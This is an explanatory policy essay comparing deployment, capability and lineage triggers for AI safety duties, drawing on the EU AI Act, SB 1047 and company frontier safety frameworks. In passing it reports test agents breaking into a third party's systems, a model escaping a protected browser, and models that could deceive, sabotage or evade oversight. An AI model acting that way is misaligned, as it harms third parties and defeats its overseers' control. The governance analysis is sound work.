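# Should AI safety obligations attach to capabilities, deployments or model lineages?

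## What sets off a safety duty, and four ways a model can be repurposed

AI safety regulation requires people who build or use artificial intelligence to test it, document it, protect it from theft and misuse, and report when it causes harm. Few of these duties apply to everyone. A garage that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions needs less scrutiny than a company training a model that might help someone build a weapon, so legislators apply the heavier duties to only part of the field. A duty's trigger is the fact that makes it apply. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI in force since August 2024, contains several triggers. Some of its duties begin when a company offers a system for a sensitive purpose such as hiring, and others when the computation used to train a model passes a fixed amount.

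Legislators and researchers disagree about whether the trigger for a safety duty should be the use of an AI system, a dangerous ability of the underlying model, or the model's descent from another model that is already under duties. The choice matters more because models are routinely repurposed, meaning that they are put to a use or into a form that their original makers did not intend or assess. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 of them, and that many seem to be altered versions of earlier ones.

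### Trigger, duty holder and duty

People arguing about AI law tend to conflate three questions: what triggers a duty, who must perform it, and what that person must do. In SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, the trigger was a fact about the model: training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The model's developer would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm.

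Legislators can decide separately what triggers a safety duty, what it covers and who bears it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a possible law that would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations. Although a single model would trigger the law, it would govern the whole company, including how it guards against sabotage by its own staff. Williams and colleagues separate the source of a risk from the bearer of the duty. They distinguish the upstream developer, who trained the original model, from the downstream modifier, who changes it. Suppose a modifier uses the upstream developer's online service to train a model further on data about chemical weapons. Legislators could require the upstream developer to watch for this and cut off access, even though the modifier created the danger.

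Objections to a trigger are often objections to the duty it sets off. The downstream duties that Williams and colleagues list range from signing a register to producing a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its setting. A trigger that covers thousands of firms might be tolerable if they only have to register, but ruinous if each has to produce a safety case.

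### Models, systems and the ways of changing them

A model is different from the product, or system, that contains it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent line between models and systems. They propose defining a model as trained parameters, the numbers also known as weights, together with the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system would then consist of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts. This distinction fits Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

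In a chatbot, for instance, the system includes the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation and the database from which the chatbot retrieves documents. A small adapter trained on top of the frozen original weights belongs to the model, because it consists of trained numbers and does nothing on its own. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are harder to classify, because some follow hand-written rules and others are trained. According to the European Commission, an AI agent, which uses a model to carry out tasks over many steps, will typically count as a system because it has some form of interface.

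In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model, because components the developers had added led the model to produce the material.

Several processes can produce a new model or system, and each leaves different traces. Training from scratch repeatedly adjusts a model's weights using a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, which researchers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

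Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new data, usually far less than the original training used. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes around 1 per cent of the compute of the main training run. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest version by averaging them, and may involve no further training. In distillation, a developer collects a large number of one model's answers and trains another model on them. Because this doesn't copy any weights, the new model can have a different size and architecture.

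Other modifications do not change the weights. A developer can connect a model to a web browser or to a program that runs code, or write scaffolding, which is software that splits a task into steps and passes results between copies of the model. A developer can also let the model use more inference compute, the computation it performs when it answers or acts. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this a standard way to improve performance. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has longer to work on them.

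Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions do not settle when a modified model legally becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it makes no sense to require major disclosures after every small adjustment to the weights, but they also doubt that anyone can write general criteria that will still fit as the technology changes. In the EU, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) takes on the duties of that model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

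### Three triggers and two stand-ins

Under a deployment trigger, duties begin when someone offers or uses a system for a purpose the law lists. Lawyers usually look to the intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and documentation. The reasoning is that harm reaches people through particular uses, and the same model can suggest recipes in one product and turn down job applicants in another. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered until March 2025, followed this design. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that it would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system's decisions could materially affect a person's access to things like employment, banking or insurance.

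Under a capability trigger, duties begin when a model has a dangerous ability, such as giving a non-expert real help towards a biological weapon, or finding and exploiting software flaws on its own. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and since rescinded, contained a definition of this kind. It covered models that performed well at such tasks or could easily be modified to do so. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that safeguards on the released version did not exempt a model. Several AI companies have set themselves similar thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of dangerous capability to safeguards.

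Under a lineage trigger, a law that covers a model also covers, at least in part, the models that others make from it. SB 1047 had such a clause, which would have applied to any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million. How far lineage should extend is an open question. Narrow definitions of a derivative model include only models that start from another model's weights, while wider ones add models that learned from another's outputs. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a stranger case, in which a covered model does much of the work of discovering a new architecture, and its developer then trains a new model on that architecture with far less compute. It is unclear whether the new model would count as a descendant.

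Legislators often replace capability with something easier to measure, usually training compute. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more carries systemic risk, its term for the large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 both set the threshold at 10^26. Bullock and colleagues warn that compute is a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. The other substitute is the size of the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, whatever models it produces.

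### One model, four cases

An invented example makes the designs easier to compare. A company trains a general-purpose model, Alder, with 3×10^25 FLOP. That would take 10,000 A100 chips roughly sixteen weeks at full speed, which real training runs never reach. The company trains Alder to refuse requests for help with weapons and then releases it with open weights. Anyone may download and alter it, and the company cannot recall the copies. Four other companies then adopt it.

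| Case | What the company does | What happens to Alder's weights | Training compute the company spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builds Alder into a hiring tool | Unchanged | None |
| 2 | Fine-tunes Alder on virology data | Altered | 3×10^21 FLOP (0.01% of Alder's) |
| 3 | Trains a smaller model on Alder's outputs | None carried over | 10^24 FLOP in all (about 3% of Alder's) |
| 4 | Adds tools and a hundred times more inference compute | Unchanged | None |

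In case 1, the company writes standing instructions, feeds in applicants' CVs and builds a screen that shows recruiters a ranking. It uses Alder exactly as the developer released it, but the resulting system is new and affects a new group of people. The developer may never learn that the tool exists.

The company in case 2 needs about sixteen A100 chips for a week. It may be studying potato viruses or want an assistant for vaccine research. The same training could help somebody who wants to make a human virus more dangerous. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which this happened with harmless, commonly used datasets.

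Case 3 produces a model with its own weights and possibly its own architecture. The model inherits Alder's ways of answering and solving problems, and perhaps some of the knowledge that Alder's developer wanted Alder to withhold. The company may have copied Alder's refusals too, or left them out of the training data.

In case 4, the company does no further training but gives Alder a browser and the ability to write and run code, and lets it work through a problem at a hundred times the usual length. If Alder's developer tested it only on short questions and without tools, the results may be a poor guide to what this system can do.

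### What a good trigger has to do

Several researchers have listed what a trigger or legal definition needs, and their lists largely overlap. Jonas Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) says a legal definition should cover everything that needs regulating and nothing else, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Williams and colleagues want a criterion that is a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not overly inclusive. For repurposed models, most of these requirements can be reduced to four tests.

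A good trigger catches dangerous changes even when the people making them want to avoid it. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, summarising a series of workshops on AI regulation, give an example from banking. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so many people and businesses split a large transaction into several small ones. An AI developer facing a strict threshold would have a similar reason to adjust its accounting to stay below it. It also matters who decides whether a threshold has been crossed. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite New York's experience as a warning against letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them.

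It also spares harmless changes. By late 2023 more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, and most of what such customers do is harmless, like the potato research. Compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones, and Williams and colleagues add that regulators have a limited number of people who can judge a safety case. Risk rises by degrees, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, but a threshold is a single cutoff, so some error is unavoidable. A stricter threshold that catches more of the dangerous modifications will generally catch more of the harmless ones too.

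The trigger has to be usable before the harm occurs. Bommasani and colleagues call the point when a fact can first be measured its "determination time". A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test the model only once it exists and count its users only after release. Timing matters for Alder because a duty to secure the weights achieves little once strangers have downloaded them.

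The trigger should also place the duty on someone who can carry it out, which takes both knowledge and control. Repurposing tends to divide these between different parties. In case 2, Alder's developer knows how the refusals came about but cannot see or stop the fine-tuning. The virology company holds the weights and can run tests on them, but it may not realise that the refusals have weakened. If Alder's developer had kept the weights private and offered fine-tuning only through an online service, it could have inspected the virology data and turned the customer away, but the customer would have had much less access to the model for finding or fixing a problem.

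## The case for attaching duties to deployments

Some people argue from examples like case 1 that the law should attach safety duties to deployments, where somebody puts a model to use. The company in that case did not change Alder's weights, yet its hiring tool can keep people from getting jobs. Tests of Alder before release could not have shown whether the tool would rank older applicants unfairly, because nobody had built the tool yet.

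### Why safety might not belong to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They write that building a model that nobody can misuse is like "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that lure people to a harmful web page. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model is never shown. A model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails, and would be useless for marketing.

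Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so only a model that refused all bioengineering requests would be certain not to help. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

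Engineers in older fields already assess safety for specific deployments. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that traditional safety engineering assesses a self-driving vehicle for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Frontier AI researchers usually study risks that aren't tied to one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

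Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, use cars to illustrate how risk depends on use. An experienced driver taking a large Ford truck through town at 10 miles per hour is less dangerous than a teenager driving a small Fiat at 90. Likewise, a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may become unreliable in rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, although nobody has altered it. But carmakers also have to meet safety standards before they sell a vehicle, so the analogy is a better argument for adding rules on use than for dropping rules on the product. Frazier and Reddie themselves would let high compute trigger closer scrutiny.

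A 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, adds a practical argument. According to a summary by AI-Radar, an Italian website, released models can be copied at almost no cost, so licences and restrictions on open weights burden the companies that comply while less scrupulous ones get around them. The article proposes sorting deployments by risk and scaling the duties to match. This suits a model like Alder, because its developer cannot recall the copies but an inspector can find and visit a bank or hospital that uses one.

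Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful regardless of how it is used. They would also keep testing models for new abilities, such as carrying out a whole hacking operation, so that others can prepare defences. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that work on models is useful and deny only that it can establish that a model is safe to release.

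Their argument is weakest for dangers that a model poses wherever it is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a tendency to deceive people may develop during training, before there is a deployment to regulate. Users can rarely detect it and may be the people it harms. A duty that starts when an employer adopts the model would come late and fall on someone who can do little about it.

### How the EU AI Act uses intended purpose

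The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems put the deployment view into law. They depend on a system's intended purpose, which under Article 3(12) includes the specific context and conditions of use stated by the provider. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it or starts using it under its own name. Whether a provider has these duties therefore depends largely on how it describes its own system.

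Article 6 makes a system high-risk by either of two routes. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, if the AI is the product or one of its safety components and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, in areas that include biometrics, education, employment, migration and access to essential services (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas).

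Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems because they pose no significant risk. Examples include systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, or prepare material for somebody else's assessment. A system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating things like their performance at work, is never exempt. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

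Most of the duties fall on the provider. Before release, the provider must identify risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must also check the quality of its data, test and document the system, and design it to keep logs and to let a person oversee and stop it. The system then goes through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. For some systems, an outside body carries out the assessment.

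Article 26 gives the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system in the course of their work, a shorter list of duties. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. It must keep the logs for at least six months, and employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

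None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III uses will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Because no one has enforced the high-risk rules yet, any judgement of how they handle repurposing has to rest on their wording.

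### When someone changes the purpose

Article 25 covers repurposing. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 25(1)(c), a company also becomes the provider if it takes a system that was not high-risk and changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that bought a general office assistant and used it to rank job applicants would become the provider, even if it never changed the software's code or weights.

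The original provider then stops counting as the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one. The European Union rewrote this part of Article 25 in the Omnibus. The original provider now has to give the new provider enough technical documentation to check compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. National authorities will be able to fine companies that fail to do so. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

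The Omnibus changed Article 6 less, adding three paragraphs on safety components and leaving Annex III unchanged. For instance, AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component. But any system whose failure would endanger health and safety does count, regardless of what the provider intended.

Intended purpose is hardest to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because it has no particular purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where its capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. The Commission published the draft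 in May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. Consultation ran until 23 July, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, and the final guidelines, which will not bind the courts, are due by the end of the year. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Under the draft, a provider has a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses everywhere it describes its product. Doing so keeps its system out of the high-risk category and would normally free it from helping a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer would then have all the provider's duties but little right to the information it needs to perform them. Article 25(4) helps somewhat by requiring suppliers of AI models and other components used in high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. It is unclear from the text how this requirement fits with the opt-out.

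Even some of the EU's outright bans depend on more than a system's purpose. From 2 December 2026 the Act prohibits offering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks this rule if its system's purpose is to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if the system's design, training or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their argument, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person has consented. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes worthwhile.

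### Listing harmful uses in advance

A law that regulates AI by purpose needs a list of purposes, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can write one. They expect frontier AI to open up new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity, while most legislators are generalists with little time to study the technology. A list can also cover harmless uses. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024), Dean Ball discusses the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. At OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o, a researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and the model guessed how he felt. Ball asks whether this ability makes ChatGPT unlawful in European schools.

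Ball would prefer to regulate conduct, so that the law treats fraud the same way whatever tools the fraudster uses, and to update existing laws where AI makes new crimes possible. People sometimes call this regulating use too, but it differs from attaching duties to deployments. A ban on fraud applies only to someone who commits it, whereas a provider under Article 6 has to assess its hiring tool before anyone has treated an applicant unfairly.

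Defenders of a list can answer that legislators may revise it. The European Commission must review Annex III every year and may add uses at least as risky as those already listed. But Article 7 restricts this power to the areas Annex III already names. The Commission could add a new way of screening job applicants, but a new area, such as running biology laboratories, would require new legislation.

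Supporters of deployment duties can also answer that capability testing requires just as much foresight. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) questions whether anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when regulators certified it. It recommends evaluating systems continuously in real use and regulating AI the way the law regulates consequential human activities such as driving or practising medicine.

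Both answers work best where institutions have made similar decisions for a long time. Employers and banks discriminated long before they had AI, so legislators can name hiring and lending as uses to regulate with some confidence. Legislators know much less about what someone might do with an AI agent that can run thousands of experiments or probe thousands of computers, and the people most likely to use one for serious harm will not declare that purpose in marketing material.

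### What deployers pay and what they know

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on using AI can be more burdensome than rules on developing it, since far more companies use AI than build it. Rules on use are often presented as the less burdensome option because they leave developers alone. Their main example is Texas's HB 1709, a bill with the same basic framework as proposals in at least a dozen US states. It would have applied to developers, distributors and business users of AI, apart from small businesses, and would have covered narrow statistical tools as well as general-purpose models.

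The problem was that the bill defined "decision" broadly enough to include the small choices leading up to a final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a vacancy on social media. The platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, so the business might have to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for posting it. The same could happen if an employer used a language model to help draft the job description. A small business is an odd example given the exemption, but a medium-sized employer would have faced the same problem.

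The cost could also slow the spread of useful technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who finds that economies gain from general-purpose technologies mostly when many people experiment with them. If each experiment needs an impact assessment, senior managers will decide which ones go ahead, and some firms won't experiment at all.

Much of this burden came from how Texas drafted its bill, and a narrower law could avoid it. Under the EU's AI Act, an employer that used a language model only to tidy up a job description could probably rely on the exception for narrow or preparatory tasks. The Act also leaves most of the technical work to the provider and gives ordinary deployers duties they can manage, such as training the staff who oversee the system.

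Even when duties are drafted narrowly, deployers may lack the knowledge to meet them. HB 1709 would have made deployers answer questions about the inner workings of AI systems that Ball and Ramakrishnan think even expert researchers might struggle to answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities and making a model resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. The AI Act mostly avoids requiring such work from deployers, but under Article 25 a deployer that repurposes a system takes over the provider's duties. The objection that deployers lack the necessary knowledge is therefore strongest in those cases.

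Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model are expensive for the rest of society, and argue that developers, who profit from good uses, have a moral responsibility to bear some of the cost of bad ones. They suggest, among other things, requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That duty would still attach to deployment, but it would fall on a company that can see some of what its users are doing.

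### Applying the rule to Alder

The high-risk rules are meant for systems like the hiring tool in case 1. The company built a new system from Alder, so it is a provider without needing Article 25(1)(c). Ranking applicants by their CVs probably counts as profiling, which would rule out the exceptions. From December 2027 the company would have to test the tool for unfairness and design it so that a recruiter can overrule the ranking, and it is well placed to do both. It may find the data rules harder to meet, since Article 10 sets standards for training data and the company has never seen Alder's.

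Article 25(4) would require Alder's developer to agree in writing what help it will give. The exemption for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models. But the company may have downloaded Alder without telling anyone, and the Act does not specify how two parties who have never been in touch would agree.

In case 2 the virology model would probably escape the high-risk rules. Annex III does not include virology research, and the Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The high-risk rules would therefore not cover a laboratory working on potato viruses, or one whose model has lost its refusals and can now help make a human virus more dangerous. The fine-tuning is also far too small to count under the separate one-third rule for modified models. Someone using the model for purely personal reasons would not be a deployer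 under the Act, although criminal law would still apply. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context works against a deployment trigger here, because the regulator sees only a declared purpose and, like the model, lacks information about what a user intends.

The smaller model in case 3 triggers duties only if its maker or a customer puts it to a listed use. In a hiring tool, it would trigger the same duties as Alder, and regulators would not need to prove where it came from. If the company sells it as a customer-service chatbot and consistently excludes high-risk uses, the high-risk rules would not apply, even if the company had left out all of Alder's refusals.

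In case 4, the agent's status depends largely on how the company describes it. If the company advertises the agent as able to do almost any office work and excludes nothing, the Commission's draft would make it high-risk, and the new tools would strengthen that conclusion by making more of the listed uses feasible. If the company consistently excludes the listed uses, the agent is not high-risk. Adding the same tools to a hiring system that had already passed its assessment, however, could well be a substantial modification. If the browser, code execution and extra computation had made Alder good at breaking into other people's computers, that alone would not make the agent high-risk.

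## The case for attaching duties to measured dangerous capability

An agent that can break into other people's computers is dangerous however its maker markets it. People who want safety duties to attach to dangerous capabilities start from cases like this. Whatever the user's intent or the product's purpose, a model cannot give expert help with a virus unless it has the expertise. Loss of control also depends on capability, because a model that tried to evade its developer's oversight would need the ability to do it.

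A model can also have dangerous capabilities before it is deployed. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents running one of the tests compromised a third party's systems, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the third party was Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, and that the model was unreleased. A duty that began when a company offered a system for a listed purpose would not have applied.

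A capability trigger still needs a list, but of abilities instead of uses, and it can be much shorter. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks an ability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three abilities that qualify are helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI can test a model for these three without predicting how a bank or a games studio will use it.

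### Where three companies draw the line

Frontier safety frameworks are the most detailed examples of this design. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' policies, most of which set capability thresholds. The frameworks began as voluntary promises. They have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI now has a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for meeting the Californian and European requirements.

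The table paraphrases the main thresholds in OpenAI's framework, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Ability | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons; a second threshold covers replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological threat without human involvement | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale (also covers nuclear and radiological weapons) |
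| Hacking | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; a higher threshold covers automating any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

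The list of abilities is short, but the companies disagree about what belongs on it. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations using them, but it applies only where people rely heavily on a system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could cross this threshold inside an AI company and stay below it in a games studio, so even a capability framework can depend partly on deployment.

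Several of the thresholds measure how much a model helps compared with a fixed baseline. When OpenAI measures help to novices making weapons, its baseline is the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, its models could reach a dangerous level through a series of small steps, none large enough to meet the threshold.

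### What counts as crossing a threshold

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. To estimate what an attacker could get out of the model, it tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best scaffolding available. If it plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model. It treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to use a model. Because the scores alone do not settle the decision, a group of senior staff reviews the evidence, orders deeper studies if necessary, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

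Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its actual thresholds, in case a model crosses one of the actual thresholds before its next full assessment. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on predefined tests because they might miss new risks or be too cautious. It now publishes its reasoning in risk reports every three to six months.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research leaves a lot to judgement. The company crosses it if, for example, it observes or expects AI progress at twice the previous rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If progress were normally ninefold a year, doubling the rate would make it 81-fold, because two years of growth would fit into one. Anthropic revised the definition twice between April and July 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because expected progress counts, a trigger worded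 like this can take effect before the dangerous capability exists. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

### What follows, and the example of Astra

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches its High level. For a model that reaches the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before releasing a model that has crossed one of its main thresholds, and recommends a level of security for the model's weights. For its lower biological threshold, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests, checks on users who want exemptions, and protections against theft.

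Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response. OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools, including internal uses, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It had also stopped some training for two weeks, although that pause followed the Hugging Face break-in.

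By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with more reliable refusals and broader monitoring, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

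In the Astra case, a capability trigger changed what OpenAI did before release but left the company much discretion. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and decided for itself when the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but was still rewriting it in mid-August.

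### When a changed model needs another test

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it, and adding significant features. Distilled models and minor updates count if they turn out unexpectedly capable. Otherwise, if OpenAI has found a model to be below the High level, versions it fine-tunes or distills from that model ordinarily need no further safety measures.

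Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, with an exception for some small, low-risk releases. It checks later versions for meaningful new abilities, taking into account each version's origin, size and benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if the gains could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Two versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run.

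Anthropic publishes a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks. Its 2024 policy was more mechanical and called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements.

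OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use a model's lineage to save work, letting an earlier test result stand until there is reason to doubt it. This is sensible when one company makes both versions and has all the test records. It works less well for someone outside the company who downloads an open-weight model, has no such records and never promised to follow any framework.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

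In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic announced two products built on the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

Fable and Mythos share a model, so a test of underlying ability should give the same result for both. Their safeguards differ because they have different users: for Fable, Anthropic mostly has to control what people can get the model to do, whereas for Mythos it also has to check who they are. A law could likewise use capability to determine whether duties apply and deployment to determine what they require. The July version of Anthropic's policy already lists exemptions for trusted users among its safeguards against biological misuse. But it has no threshold for hacking,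 so its thresholds alone would not account for Fable's cybersecurity safeguards.

Repurposing could upset this arrangement even if the model and its capabilities stayed the same. If a laboratory obtained Mythos for vaccine research and then let outsiders use it, Anthropic would lose its reason for trusting the user. Anthropic could deal with this through its access rules as long as it controlled the service. But Google DeepMind says it protects model weights because anyone who obtains them may be able to remove any safeguards.

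### The American order: a trigger with no mandatory duty

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, do not count towards the designation.

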